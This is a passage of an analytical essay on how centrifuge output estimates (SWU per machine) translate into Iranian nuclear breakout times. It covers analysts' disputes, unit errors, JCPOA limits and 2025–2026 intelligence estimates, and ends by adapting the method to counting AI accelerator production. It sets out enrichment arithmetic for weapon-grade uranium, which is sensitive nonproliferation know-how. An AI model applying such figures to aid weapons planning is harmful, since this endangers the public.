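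Albright and Brannan (2009) replied for the Institute on November 30 in *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article*. Their own average for nine months of 2009 was 0.6 to 0.7 SWU per centrifuge, which they considered "undoubtedly too low" because the IAEA's count included machines that were broken or not in use. They thought 1.0 to 1.5 SWU was reasonable for new cascades at Fordow, arguing that Iran was learning from Natanz, where at least the newer machines seemed to have improved.

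FAS and the Institute therefore disagreed more about how much each centrifuge would produce at Fordow than about how much each had produced at Natanz. FAS's 0.44 was an average for existing machines, while the Institute's 1.0 to 1.5 was a forecast for machines that Iran had not yet installed. The Institute's estimate for Natanz to date was 0.6 to 0.7, which was closer to FAS's figure.

American officials had said that Fordow was the right size to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one or two bombs a year, and the Institute pointed out that its own estimate was similar. According to Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009), Iran would have had to quadruple its machines' output to produce that much. Oelrich and Barzashka would not accept a White House number without seeing the calculation, which was fair, since the briefing had not said what material Iran would start from.

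#### Predicting the output of Natanz

On December 4 the Institute tested FAS's rate of 0.44 against production at Natanz. In *Further Comments Regarding the BAS Article on Fordow*, Albright and Brannan (2009) multiplied the rate by the 3,936 machines that the IAEA had reported in November and calculated how much enriched uranium hexafluoride those machines should make in a year. The result was 532 kg at tails of 0.25 percent and 704 kg at 0.40 percent. Natanz was actually producing about 83 kg a month, or 996 kg a year.

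This looked damaging, but some of the inputs were wrong. Barzashka and Oelrich (2009), in *Response to Critiques Against Fordow Analysis*, pointed out that they had used 0.25 percent only in example calculations and that their figure for Natanz was 0.46. They had also used the number of machines operating over the whole period instead of the low count at its end. Correcting one input at a time closes most of the gap:

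| Machines | Tails | Predicted output in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3,936 | 0.25 percent | 532 kg |
| 3,936 | 0.40 percent | 704 kg |
| 3,936 | 0.46 percent | about 770 kg |
| 4,500 | 0.46 percent | about 880 kg |

The remaining 110 kg or so came down to who had weighed the uranium.

#### Logbooks, cold traps and tails

The Institute's 83 kg a month came from Iran's logbooks. FAS preferred the IAEA's calibrated measurements, which appeared in the footnotes of the agency's reports. Barzashka and Oelrich wrote that the logbooks slightly understated the feed and overstated the product by more, so using them would overestimate the centrifuges' performance. They had good reason to be suspicious, because inspectors who checked the plant's inventory in 2008 found a significant error in Iran's calculation of its output, as the Institute acknowledged.

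The next inventory, in November 2009, was closer to the logbooks than to the calibrated measurements made between inventories. *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program* (Albright and Walrond, March 2010) compared the three figures for roughly the same year. Inspectors found 969 kg of new product in the inventory, the logbooks recorded 924 kg for a period about two weeks shorter, and the calibrated measurements added up to only 814 kg.

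Albright and Walrond attributed the shortfall to enriched uranium in the cold traps, which are chilled vessels that collect the gas as a solid. Between inventories, inspectors measured the product in the cylinders but not in the traps. This omission had a larger effect over short periods. In the ten weeks after inspectors emptied the traps for the inventory, the cylinders gained only 159 kg while Iran recorded 257 kg of production.

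This is one party's account of the IAEA's findings, and the periods do not match exactly. Even if it is entirely right, the correction is modest. With 969 kg of product, 4,500 machines and tails between 0.40 and 0.46 percent, the average is 0.48 to 0.53 SWU per machine. The material in the traps could raise FAS's figure to about 0.5, but not to 1.

Missing product also affects the calculated concentration of uranium-235 in the tails. Barzashka and Oelrich had calculated 0.46 percent by requiring the uranium-235 in the feed to equal the uranium-235 in the product and tails. The Institute accused them of forcing the numbers to match, and they replied that they had assumed conservation of mass. They also criticised the Institute's figure of 0.4 percent, because the IAEA had reported only that some particles were depleted "down to" that level, making it a minimum rather than an average.

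Calculating the tails from conservation of mass is sound only if the analyst has counted all the product. Any enriched uranium missing from the product count is assigned to the tails, which makes them look richer than they were. Raising the product by 19 percent, from 814 to 969 kg, for the same amount of feed lowers the calculated tails from 0.46 to about 0.41 percent uranium-235. The Institute may have reached roughly the right value, but the footnote it relied on did not establish that value.

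#### Whether the listed machines were running

The Institute's best evidence for idle machines was that daily output stayed at 2.75 kg from June to October 2009 while the number of operating centrifuges fell from about 4,920 to 3,936. Either the remaining machines had become 25 percent more productive, or the ones Iran switched off had been contributing little.

Barzashka and Oelrich objected that the Institute was using IAEA counts to support its argument after dismissing them elsewhere. They asked whether Iran waited for inspectors to arrive before turning on its machines. They argued that the Institute's higher rates could be correct only if at least half of the listed machines were idle, which nobody had shown. Using the lowest count in every period would raise their own estimate from 0.44 to just 0.47.

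They also thought that the steady output might be misleading. The calibrated measurements showed a smaller improvement, from 0.43 SWU before August to 0.49 afterwards. An increase in the product's enrichment from 3.5 to 3.8 percent uranium-235 would account for all of it, and nobody outside knew the exact enrichment over such a short period. The separative-work formula supports their explanation, since the richer product takes about 14 percent more work, which matches the increase from 0.43 to 0.49.

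Another of their calculations is harder to accept. They wrote that the logbooks implied a jump from 0.46 SWU in early summer to 1.0 in the autumn, and took this as a sign that the logbooks were unreliable over short periods. But they also wrote that the logbooks showed about 2.8 kg a day in both periods, which, with the reported number of machines, gives little more than 0.5 SWU for the autumn.

The suspicion about idle machines had some support. Albright and Walrond reported that in 2011 the IAEA noted that some centrifuges in the operating cascades might not be enriching. The FAS average can still predict output, because dividing a plant's production by all the listed machines already accounts for the broken ones. Multiplying that average by a later count made in the same way gives a sound estimate, as long as the share of broken machines has not changed. An analyst who calculated the rate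 for running machines only and then multiplied it by all the listed machines would overestimate output.

### What happened to the IR-1's output

The Institute lowered its estimate on February 11, 2010, when Albright and Walrond estimated that the average IR-1 at Natanz produced between 0.5 and 1.0 SWU a year. Arms Control Wonk's *Consensus Emerges on Iran's Centrifuges* (2010) announced a truce in the "SWU Wars" because five sets of estimates now largely overlapped. Pollack acknowledged that not everyone involved would agree the argument was over.

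Output per centrifuge rose almost immediately. Between late November 2009 and the end of January 2010, Iran recorded 117 kg of product a month from 3,772 centrifuges, up from 86 kg a month from 3,936 in the previous period. Albright and Walrond calculated that average output per centrifuge had risen from about 0.6 to 0.9 SWU a year, but warned that one period was not enough to establish a lasting improvement.

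The improvement lasted for about a year. The Institute's later series gives two values for most periods, apparently because it divided the same output by the number of machines at the start and at the end:

| Period | SWU per machine per year |
|---|---|
| December 2007 to May 2008 | 0.43 to 0.47 |
| May to August 2008 | 0.69 to 0.80 |
| February to May 2009 | 0.49 to 0.62 |
| August to October 2009 | 0.55 to 0.64 |
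| November 2009 to January 2010 | 0.88 to 0.92 |
| August to October 2010 | 0.78 to 0.99 |
| May to August 2011 | 0.74 |

So the Institute's own series for 2009 is much closer to FAS's 0.44 than to 1.0. But FAS had also predicted gradual progress, and the average rose by about half within months. Anyone still using 0.44 in 2010 would have underestimated output at Natanz by half. The forecast of 1.0 to 1.5 was too high for every period in the series.

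As late as July 2010, the *Financial Times* quoted Oelrich of FAS as saying that Iran's centrifuges were working at only 20 percent efficiency. Albright, Brannan and Stricker (2010), in *What is Iran's competence in operating centrifuges?*, replied that the latest average was 0.9 SWU and that Iran's target seemed to be between 1.36 and 2, which made the efficiency 45 to 66 percent. Such a percentage depends on two uncertain numbers, the actual output and the output it is compared with. An output of 0.9 would be only 30 percent of the Institute's theoretical maximum of 3.

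The average may have risen because weak machines dropped out, rather than because Iran had learned to run its centrifuges better. Around that time the Stuxnet malware destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, and Iran switched off many more. Albright and Walrond suggest that the machines still running had been the better performers all along. When Iran restarted the affected cascades, performance fell again. In the year to August 2011, Iran needed about 5,860 machines to produce 150 kg a month. At the previous year's output per machine, 4,820 would have been enough.

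Ageing may have contributed to the decline, since many of the machines were nearly five years old. Poor manufacturing and damage from Stuxnet are also possible causes, and Albright and Walrond did not think the available data could separate them. They found that Natanz was using about 13 kg of feed for each kilogram of product, instead of the expected 10 kg. They thought much of the excess had gone into dump tanks, where operators send gas from cascades in trouble to keep it from diluting the product. Their series leaves out the separative work in those tanks, which they estimated at about a tenth of the total.

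Estimates of the IR-1's output have never converged on a single value. During the 2015 negotiations, Washington assumed 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year per machine and Tehran assumed 0.66, according to *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* (Heinonen and Henderson, 2015). The 5,060 machines that the deal would allow would produce about 3,300 SWU a year at Tehran's figure and about 5,100 at the top of Washington's range, and the estimated breakout time changes in proportion. IAEA data showed the machines occasionally reaching 1 SWU a year or slightly more. Iran Watch's 2025 figure of about 0.8 is within the range recorded at Natanz since 2010.

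### The advanced models

Analysts have had much less production data for the later centrifuges. Heinonen and Henderson estimated 3 to 5 SWU for the IR-2m in 2015, when Iran's six IR-2m cascades were still idle. Ten years later, Iran Watch still based its estimate of 4 to 5 SWU for the IR-2m and IR-4 on the Pakistani centrifuge from which they were derived. The IR-1's record is a reason to treat such figures as upper limits.

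The Institute appears to have used lower rates. With the pilot area at Natanz included, its total for installed centrifuges in February 2025 was about 13,200 SWU higher than its total for those enriching. The difference came from some 3,700 idle centrifuges, mostly IR-2ms with some IR-4s and IR-6s, which works out to about 3.5 SWU each. This is an average of assumed rates, and no one could check it against output because the machines were idle.

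Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, used plant data from the IAEA's May 2025 report to calculate the capacity of a cascade of 175 IR-6s in two separate ways. Both gave 912 SWU a year, or 5.2 SWU per machine. This is about half of the 10 SWU that Iranian officials or media had claimed, and below Iran Watch's range of 6 to 10. The agreement between the two calculations makes an arithmetic error less likely, but the rate could still change, since the IR-1's output varied considerably from year to year.

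### Uranium or uranium hexafluoride

Part of the gap between Iranian claims and outside estimates may come from the use of two SWU units, since counting by the weight of the gas rather than the uranium in it makes every rate about 1.48 times higher.

Analysts can easily mix up units when working back from output. Natanz's 2.75 kg a day was uranium hexafluoride. An analyst who forgot to convert it to uranium would get about 3,310 SWU a year instead of 2,240, or 0.74 per machine instead of 0.50. That error is larger than the one from choosing the wrong tails value of the two that FAS and the Institute disputed, and it would be hard to notice because 0.74 is also a plausible figure.

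Statements by Ali Akbar Salehi, who headed Iran's Atomic Energy Organisation, show how the same machine can be given two ratings. In September 2009 he gave the IR-1's capacity as 2.1 SWU. In August 2014 he said it was nominally over 3 but less than 2 in practice. Heinonen and Henderson assumed he was now using the weight of the gas, and converted his practical figure to 1.3. The same conversion turns a nominal 3.1 into 2.1, so the two statements agree if he changed units between them.

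Iran Watch's ranges for the advanced models show a similar pattern. The bottom of each range comes from estimates by the Institute, and the top from Iranian claims that may be in the larger unit. Dividing the claims by 1.47, the factor that Iran Watch uses, gives these results:

| Model | Iranian claim | Claim divided by 1.47 | Bottom of Iran Watch's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-6 | 10 | 6.8 | 6 |
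| IR-7 | 20 | 13.6 | 11 |
| IR-8 | 24 | 16.3 | 16 |
| IR-8B | 15 | 10.2 | 10 |
| IR-9 | 50 | 34.0 | 34 |

For the IR-8, IR-8B and IR-9, the entire gap between the low and high estimates could come from reading one claim in two different units. If so, the low estimate is not independent evidence of how well those machines work.

Specialists have made the mistake too. In March 2010 the Institute estimated how much weapon-grade uranium Natanz could produce in a year: 22 kg from natural uranium, or 105 to 130 kg from uranium already enriched to 3.5 percent. The Institute called both figures uranium, but Jones (2011), in *Going Nowhere Fast*, noticed that the first was correct only as a weight of uranium and the second only as a weight of uranium hexafluoride. Repeating the calculation confirms this. The 105 kg of gas contains about 71 kg of uranium, which is enough for two weapons at 25 kg each,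 not the four that 105 kg of uranium would make. According to Jones, the Institute conceded that it had "sometimes been guilty of not specifying which units we are using" and adopted a policy of stating them.

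## Converting enrichment capacity into a breakout time

The simplest breakout estimate divides the work needed, about 4,870 SWU for 25 kg from natural uranium with tails at 0.3 percent, by the work a plant can do in a year. If 3,000 IR-1s each produce 2 SWU a year, they can do 6,000 SWU a year between them and will finish in about 10 months. Other rates that analysts have used for the IR-1 give very different times:

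| SWU per machine per year | From natural uranium | From 3.5 percent uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 10 months | 2 months |
| 1.5 | 13 months | 3 months |
| 1.0 | 19 months | 5 months |
| 0.8 | 24 months | 6 months |
| 0.44 | 44 months | 11 months |

The last column assumes tails of 1 percent, which a plant in a hurry might accept, and a requirement of only about 1,190 SWU. Starting from 3.5 percent uranium instead of natural uranium changes the breakout time almost as much as going from the lowest rate to the highest. Machines producing 0.44 SWU would take 11 months with 3.5 percent uranium, about as long as machines four and a half times as productive would take with natural uranium.

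In 2009 the White House claimed that Fordow's planned 3,000 centrifuges could produce "enough for a bomb or two a year", and Albright estimated that they would need about a year to produce enough for one weapon from natural uranium. An article by FPRI, the Foreign Policy Research Institute, about the later negotiations cited both estimates. One weapon a year from natural uranium would require about 1.6 SWU per machine. Two would require 3.2, more than the Institute's theoretical maximum of 3. At the 1.0 to 1.5 SWU that the Institute thought reasonable for Fordow, one weapon would take 13 to 19 months, so Albright's estimate fits only the 1.5 SWU end of the range.

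The Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant*, an early calculation, used 0.5 SWU per machine and 27.8 kg per weapon. On those assumptions, Fordow would have needed more than four years to make enough material for a weapon from natural uranium, but slightly less than one year from 3.5 percent uranium brought from Natanz. Even with slow machines, it could therefore have matched the White House's figure of one bomb a year if Iran supplied it with enriched uranium. The four-year figure also depended on choices unrelated to the centrifuges. With 25 kg per weapon and tails of 0.3 percent, the same machines would have needed 39 months instead of 51.

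Changing the amount of weapon-grade uranium required can have a disproportionate effect on the breakout time. Zarif (2012), in *The Iranian Nuclear Program*, estimated that Fordow would need 7.8 months to make 25 kg but only 2 months to make 15 kg. The smaller amount is 60 percent of the larger but would take about a quarter of the time, probably because Iran had enough uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent to make 15 kg and would have had to make the rest from less enriched material.

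### Starting from enriched uranium

Iran's later stocks made the starting material more important still. Iran Watch estimated how long secret plants of different sizes would take to produce material for five weapons, at 20 kg each:

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work needed | 3,132 centrifuges | 1,044 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 22,425 kg | 19,464 SWU | 496 days | 1,535 days |
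| Up to 5 percent | 2,136 kg | 5,987 SWU | 153 days | 473 days |
| Up to 60 percent | 167 kg | 561 SWU | 15 days | 45 days |

Tripling the number of centrifuges cuts the time to a third, while starting with 60 percent enriched uranium instead of natural uranium cuts it to about a thirtieth. The smaller plant would finish sooner with 60 percent uranium than the larger one would with 5 percent. In May 2025 Iran had about 409 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, more than twice the amount needed for five weapons under these assumptions.

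Iran Watch calls its times theoretical minimums, and they exclude the time needed to build the plant and prepare the centrifuges. But they also assume tails of 0.3 percent whatever the starting material, and Iran had enough uranium to finish sooner by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails. If the larger plant left tails of 1 percent, the separative-work formula gives about 105 days from the 5 percent stock, instead of 153. With 60 percent uranium, raising the tails to 20 percent cuts the time from 15 days to about 7 and uses about 206 kg, half of Iran's 60 percent stock.

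The Washington Institute published a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin that lets readers try such cases. With tails at 0.4 percent, producing a kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium takes 170 SWU starting from natural uranium, 63 from 3.67 percent and 18 from 19.75 percent. In one example, cascades with a combined capacity of 6,000 SWU a year enrich 19.75 percent uranium to 90 percent and produce 338 kg a year, which gives a breakout time of about one month. The accompanying article warns that this estimate assumes perfect performance.

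A breakout also requires enough feed. At those tails, one weapon's worth takes nearly 130 kg of 19.75 percent uranium, and Iran had only just announced that it would enrich to that level. An analyst therefore has to check the size of the stock as well as the enrichment capacity. If the stock runs out, the plant has to make the remainder from less enriched uranium.

In February 2020, Iran may have had enough low-enriched uranium to make 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium. Albright and Burkhard calculated that this required about 1,250 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.5 percent, or 900 kg enriched to 4.5 percent. Iran had about 1,113 kg that they considered usable, but they did not know its average enrichment. If it was 4.5 percent, Iran had enough and needed 3.1 months, or 3.5 months with set-up time. If it was 3.5 percent, Iran had to add natural uranium and needed 4.6 months, including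 about 20 days of set-up time. They excluded another 397 kg enriched to less than 2 percent, because Iran would have had to modify its cascades to use it.

By 2022 Iran's stock of enriched uranium alone seemed to have reduced the breakout time to zero. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* was based on 43.1 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That contained about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 25 kg. But the Institute had until then defined breakout as producing 25 kg of *weapon-grade* uranium. By that definition Iran still had to enrich the uranium further, which by the formula would take less than 60 SWU. A plant producing 5,000 SWU a year would need about four days.

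### Why real cascades take longer

The simple division usually gives too short a breakout time. The separative-work formula describes an ideal cascade, in which each stage has exactly the right number of machines for the gas flowing through it and never mixes gas of different enrichments. Iran had built most of its cascades to enrich natural uranium to about 3.5 percent. Using them to make weapon-grade uranium would mean passing the material through several groups of cascades in turn, with losses along the way.

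Iran could have followed a four-step method that A. Q. Khan's team developed in Pakistan and passed on. The first step enriches natural uranium to 3.5 percent, the second to 20 percent, the third to 60 percent and the last to weapon grade. A country that already has enough 3.5 percent uranium can skip the first step. Running short of it adds a lot of time, because the country then has to take natural uranium through all four steps to make up the difference.

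In 2013 Patrick Migliorini and Houston Wood of the University of Virginia ran computer simulations of these steps with Albright and Christina Walrond. They modelled the IR-1 cascades, Iran's stocks and a possible secret plant of 3,000 IR-2ms. They tried both 3 and 5 SWU a year for the IR-2m because its performance was uncertain. The Institute later built a simpler calculator. Albright and Burkhard (2019) introduced it in *New Estimates of Iran's Breakout Capabilities at Declared Sites* as a way to estimate "realistic, minimum breakout times". The calculator uses the ideal-cascade formula, then lengthens the resulting time with corrections from the simulations.

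For the secret plant, the results can be compared with a simple division for 25 kg, starting from 3.5 percent uranium with tails at 1 percent:

| Method | SWU per IR-2m | Simple division | The Institute's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 simulation | 5 | 1.0 months | 2.2 months |
| 2019 calculator | 3.6 | 1.3 months | 3.1 months |
| 2013 simulation | 3 | 1.6 months | 4.5 months |

The Institute's times are between 2.3 and 2.8 times as long. The simulated times more than double when the output per machine falls by 40 percent, so breakout time does not always change in inverse proportion to capacity. The agreement between the two methods is weak evidence that either is right, because the calculator's corrections come from the simulations. Nobody can check either method against a real breakout, because Iran has never attempted one.

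Set-up time adds more delay, and estimates of it range from hours to months. Jones (2011), in *Recalibrating Tehran's Nuclear Breakout Capability*, wrote that a cascade settles into steady operation within a few hours, or a day or two at most. Albright and Burkhard allowed about 20 days for preparing the plant or switching it over. An apparently quasi-official study on the Iranian website nuclearenergy.ir allowed at least six months for reconnecting the cascades. Albright and Stricker, in *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Overestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon*, replied that Iranian officials had talked of reconnecting them in about a day. They thought the whole changeover would take weeks, or less if Iran prepared well.

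Adding 20 days hardly changes a one-year breakout time, but it would more than double the 15 days that Iran Watch calculated for 60 percent uranium. The result therefore depended more on the least certain input as Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew.

### Jones's dispute with the Institute

Before the simulations were published, Greg Jones and the Institute argued over how much correction the simple division needed. In 2011 Jones calculated that Natanz could produce 20 kg of highly enriched uranium in 62 days. The Institute kept its estimate of six months and called his figure unreliable even as a worst case.

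Jones assumed that Iran would use batch recycling, which means running enriched uranium through the same cascades again. The first pass would raise the enrichment level from 3.5 to 19.7 percent, and the second would raise it to 90 percent. The first pass would take 79 percent of the total time.

The Institute objected that Iran's centrifuges often broke and that its cascades lost separative work through mixing. Jones replied that the plant's total output already reflected those problems. He used 4,600 SWU a year for the whole plant, and it made no difference whether this came from 5,200 machines producing 0.89 SWU each or 5,750 producing 0.80. He also did not assume that every cascade would work flawlessly. With 35 cascades operating independently, the failure of one would reduce capacity by about 3 percent.

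The second pass was more contentious. To take uranium from 19.7 to 90 percent in one pass, Iran would have to feed the gas through more slowly, which enriches it further but reduces the separative work the machines do. The Institute expected this loss to be large, while Jones cited a figure of 3 percent from a computer model by the physicist Alexander Glaser. The Institute also reported that a former IAEA official thought one pass might not be enough. Jones calculated that two more passes would perhaps double the time for that stage, extending his total from 62 to 74 days, and raise the 19.7 percent uranium needed from about 160 to 360 kg.

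Jones had some practical evidence from Iran's pilot plant, where Iran fed uranium enriched to 3.5 percent into a standard cascade in February 2010. Normal operation would have enriched it to only 15.5 percent, but within two days Iran was producing 19.7 percent enriched uranium, which suggests that it had slowed the feed successfully. Output was at first about 80 percent of what Jones's separative-work calculation predicted, and by the summer of 2011 it was 107 percent.

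The Institute's last objection was that Iran had used much more feed than expected when starting up its plants. Jones examined the pilot plant's records and found an excess of about 60 kg of uranium. His breakout scenario required 1,870 kg, so an excess of that size would increase the requirement by about 3 percent.

Jones made the stronger argument about broken machines, and he showed that Iran could do most of what his scenario required. But Natanz had achieved its 4,600 SWU by enriching natural uranium to 3.5 percent, which is what Iran had designed the cascades to do. That record could not show how much capacity the cascades would lose when enriching 20 percent uranium to weapon grade. For that final step Jones relied on a model, as the Institute did two years later.

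The Institute went on to make an argument much like his. The Iranian study had used the IR-1's average output, 0.76 to 1.2 SWU a year, and then raised the work required for one weapon from 6,000 to 10,000 SWU to allow for inefficiency. Albright and Stricker objected that this counted the inefficiency twice. They corrected the study one step at a time:

| Correction | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| The study's original estimate | 12 to 18 months |
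| Use 6,000 SWU instead of 10,000 | 6.7 to 10.5 months |
| Start from 3.5 percent uranium | 2.2 to 3.5 months |
| Use all 18,000 installed IR-1s instead of the 9,000 enriching | 1.1 to 1.8 months |
| Add several weeks to reconfigure the cascades | 2 to 3 months |

The study's division was correct, but its inputs made the estimated breakout time too long. Including the uranium that Iran had already enriched shortens the estimate more than any other single change.

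The Institute's calculator may also double-count some losses. Albright and Burkhard gave the IR-2m 3.6 SWU a year, based on IAEA data from a working cascade of 164 machines, so that rate already reflects the losses in a cascade's normal operation. It does not cover the extra steps needed to reach weapon grade, so correcting for those is legitimate. But Albright and Burkhard say their corrections also cover cascades that are "far from ideal", and the 3.6 may already include some of that loss.

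### The JCPOA's one-year estimate

Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal ran the calculation in reverse, starting with a target breakout time and looking for limits that would achieve it. US Secretary of State John Kerry had promised to extend Iran's breakout time from about two months to at least a year. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) compares the inputs to sliders. A country can keep more enriched uranium without shortening its breakout time if it gives up some centrifuges. According to FPRI, the Institute had calculated that 6,000 IR-1s and 500 kg of low-enriched uranium would give a breakout time of one year. The final limits were tighter, at 5,060 operating IR-1s and 300 kg.

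The deal's limit on uranium stocks lengthened Iran's breakout time more than its limit on centrifuges did. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gives two sets of breakout times, evidently for natural and low-enriched uranium. Reducing the number of centrifuges from 9,000 to the 5,060 that the deal allowed lengthens the time from 6.8 months to a year in the first set, and from 1.6 to 2.9 months in the second. Without the limit on stocks, ample low-enriched uranium would therefore have kept the breakout time under three months.

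Albright and Burkhard later used their calculator to estimate breakout times before and after the deal took effect. Just before it did, Iran had more than 18,000 IR-1s and 14 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough for about eleven weapons, and they estimated a breakout time of 2.2 months. For January 2016, when the limits were in force, they estimated 12.4 months. The second estimate agreed with the American government's figure of 12 months, but it assumed that Iran could reinstall only IR-1s during the breakout.

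Iran also had about 1,000 IR-2ms in storage. If it had reinstalled those as well, the breakout time would have fallen to seven or eight months. Each IR-2m had achieved about 3.7 SWU a year in cascades, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016). The stored machines could therefore have added about 3,700 SWU a year to the 4,500 to 5,060 that the permitted IR-1s produced.

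The one-year figure includes many adjustments that a simple division leaves out. Producing 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium takes about 4,000 SWU if Iran starts with 300 kg of 3.5 percent uranium hexafluoride, uses natural uranium for the rest and leaves tails at 0.3 percent. Dividing that by the annual output of the 5,060 permitted centrifuges gives nine and a half to ten and a half months. The calculator allows Iran to add two cascades of IR-1s a month but still gives 12.4 months, because its corrections for real cascades add more time than the extra machines save.

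Albright and Burkhard considered it likely that Iran would reinstall its IR-2ms early, since they were among its best centrifuges and Iran had reinstalled a cascade of them soon after it began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. That supports their view of Iran's priorities, but one cascade at a pilot plant does not show that Iran could have reinstalled six in three months, the pace used in the calculator. They also wrote that senior Energy Department officials had told one of them privately that the American estimate left out the IR-2ms. If so, the estimate was defensible as a breakout time without those centrifuges, but the public thought it covered more than that.

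An FPRI article had criticised the one-year target before the deal was complete. It argued that a limit on the stock would work only as long as Iran kept exporting or converting the uranium it produced. Iran could pretend to have trouble with a shipment and exceed the limit before anyone was sure that a breakout had begun. A low limit on centrifuges would be harder to evade, because Iran would have to install more machines. The article also quoted Gary Samore, a former White House adviser, as saying that negotiators needed a one-year breakout time to sell the deal to Congress and American allies.

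For later years, Iran's enrichment plan tied the permitted number of advanced centrifuges to their measured performance. By the end of year 13, Iran could install 3,500 IR-4s if each produced 3.6 SWU or less, or 2,500 if each produced 5 or more. At either threshold, the total would be about 12,500 SWU. But the limit never fell below 2,500 machines, so Iran could reach 15,000 SWU by improving each machine to 6. The Institute estimated a total of 14,567 SWU, including one cascade each of IR-6s and IR-8s, which was about three times the capacity at the start of the deal. It divided the initial 12-month breakout time by three to get four months, but acknowledged that this simple scaling may underestimate the time.

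### A worst case or a best estimate

Albright and Burkhard describe the Institute's breakout times as a "credible worst-case estimate", the shortest time consistent with what outsiders know of Iran's programme, rather than the most likely outcome. The estimates include some centrifuge breakage and inefficiency, but not all the delays that Iran has suffered. Albright and Burkhard argue that an average would be too uncertain to be useful, because Iran's programme was secretive and changing quickly. An analyst who added delays to allow for incompetence might also overestimate the breakout time if Iran had become more competent.

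Using the shorter breakout estimate makes sense for someone planning a response. Albright and Stricker estimated that most international responses, including military ones, would take at least 6 to 12 months to organise. A government that expected eight months of warning but got three would be in serious trouble, and much worse off than if it had made the opposite mistake.

A minimum breakout time can still mislead people who treat it as a forecast, because it may depend on several things going well for Iran at once. If it rests on four independent assumptions, each with an even chance of being right, all four will be right only one time in sixteen. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) warns that worst-case breakout estimates can make the danger seem more immediate than it is, especially when people mistake them for the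 time to a finished weapon. Estimates had fallen from about 12 months in early 2019 to between three and six months by June 2020, yet the US State Department still judged that Iran had not decided to build a bomb. A better estimate of capacity would not have shown whether Iran intended to build one.

A worst case and a best estimate can seem to disagree even when they are compatible. Albright's worst case of "six months or less", published in March 2010, was compatible with Jones's best estimate of about eight and a half months. By late 2011 Jones had lowered his estimate to two months while the Institute defended six, and he complained that he could not tell whether the Institute's figure was still a worst case. The confusion persisted in 2012, when Zarif gave one month for 25 kg at Natanz and the Institute gave at least two to four months for the same plant, according to The Iran Primer's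 *Iran's Enrichment Pace*.

The Institute's published figures can also blur the distinction. Its headline estimate for February 2020, 3.8 months, was the average of the 3.1 and 4.6 months it had calculated for different enrichment levels, so it was not a minimum. An estimate of the shortest plausible time would be 3.1 months, or 3.5 with set-up time.

Governments need a minimum estimate to know how quickly they would have to react, and a central estimate with a range to know what Iran would probably achieve. Analysts who publish only one should say which it is and list the assumptions that shorten it. The JCPOA's one-year estimate would have been much easier to judge if officials had stated publicly that it assumed the IR-2ms would stay in storage.

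### Breakout time and time to a weapon

Breakout time covers only the production of enriched uranium gas, which Iran would still have to turn into metal and build into a weapon. Former American officials estimated that those remaining steps would take about a year, according to the Arms Control Association. In June 2020 a leaked Israeli assessment estimated six months for the uranium but about two years for a bomb.

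The time spent enriching uranium and the time spent building the weapon can overlap. Albright and Stricker criticised the Iranian study for adding a year to build a uranium-metal plant, as if Iran would finish enriching before starting construction. A country in a hurry would do both at once, so adding the separate estimates may overstate the total time. For the same reason, subtracting a standard allowance for building the weapon from the total does not give the breakout time.

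American intelligence agencies have estimated the total time Iran would need to produce enough bomb-grade uranium and build a bomb. Before June 2025 they thought Iran could probably do both in three to six months. After the strikes they raised this to between nine months and a year. In May 2026, two months into the new war, sources told Reuters that the estimate had not changed. Ynet carried the full story in *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. Iran Watch's summary of the story, *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026), gives nine months as the estimate before the strikes, but the full text gives three to six.

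The agencies' reasoning is not public. Eric Brewer, a former intelligence analyst who had led assessments of Iran's programme, told Reuters he was not surprised, because the American strikes in 2026 had not focused on nuclear targets and, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had its nuclear material. About 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent remained unaccounted for. Albright thought Israel's killing of nuclear scientists had made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb.

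Some outlets mislabeled the agencies' estimate. i24NEWS's *Iran's nuclear timeline remains one year despite US-Israeli air campaign* called the nine months to a year Iran's "breakout" timeline. Sada El-Balad's *كانت على بعد أسبوعين* reported President Trump's claim that Iran had been about two weeks from having a nuclear weapon. Two weeks is a plausible time for enriching a stock of 60 percent uranium to weapon grade, and is close to Iran Watch's estimate of 15 days for the largest secret plant it considered. But it is far shorter than the three to six months that Trump's intelligence agencies had estimated for a weapon.

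The mistake also distorts comparisons over time. The JCPOA's one-year breakout time covered only enrichment, and any time needed to build the weapon came on top of it. It also assumed a stock of 300 kg of uranium enriched to less than 4 percent, which inspectors could verify, whereas the May 2026 estimate had to allow for 440 kg at 60 percent that they could not find. Someone who took nine to twelve months as a breakout time might miss these differences and conclude that the bombing had restored roughly the margin that the JCPOA provided.

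## Adapting the calculation to packaging tools

An estimate of AI accelerator output can start from a count of packaging tools and follow much the same steps as a breakout estimate. The terms match up like this:

| Term | Enrichment | Packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Machine count | Centrifuges, installed or enriching | Bonders and other packaging tools, installed or in use |
| Output per machine | SWU per year | Good operations per year, such as dies placed in working products |
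| Work per unit | About 195 SWU per kilogram of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium | Placements per accelerator, for example 96 |
| Material in stock | Uranium enriched to 3.5, 20 or 60 percent | Dies, finished HBM stacks, part-built packages |
| Quantity that matters | 20 to 28 kg, for one weapon | The number of accelerators an agreement allows |
| Result | Breakout time | Accelerators per year |

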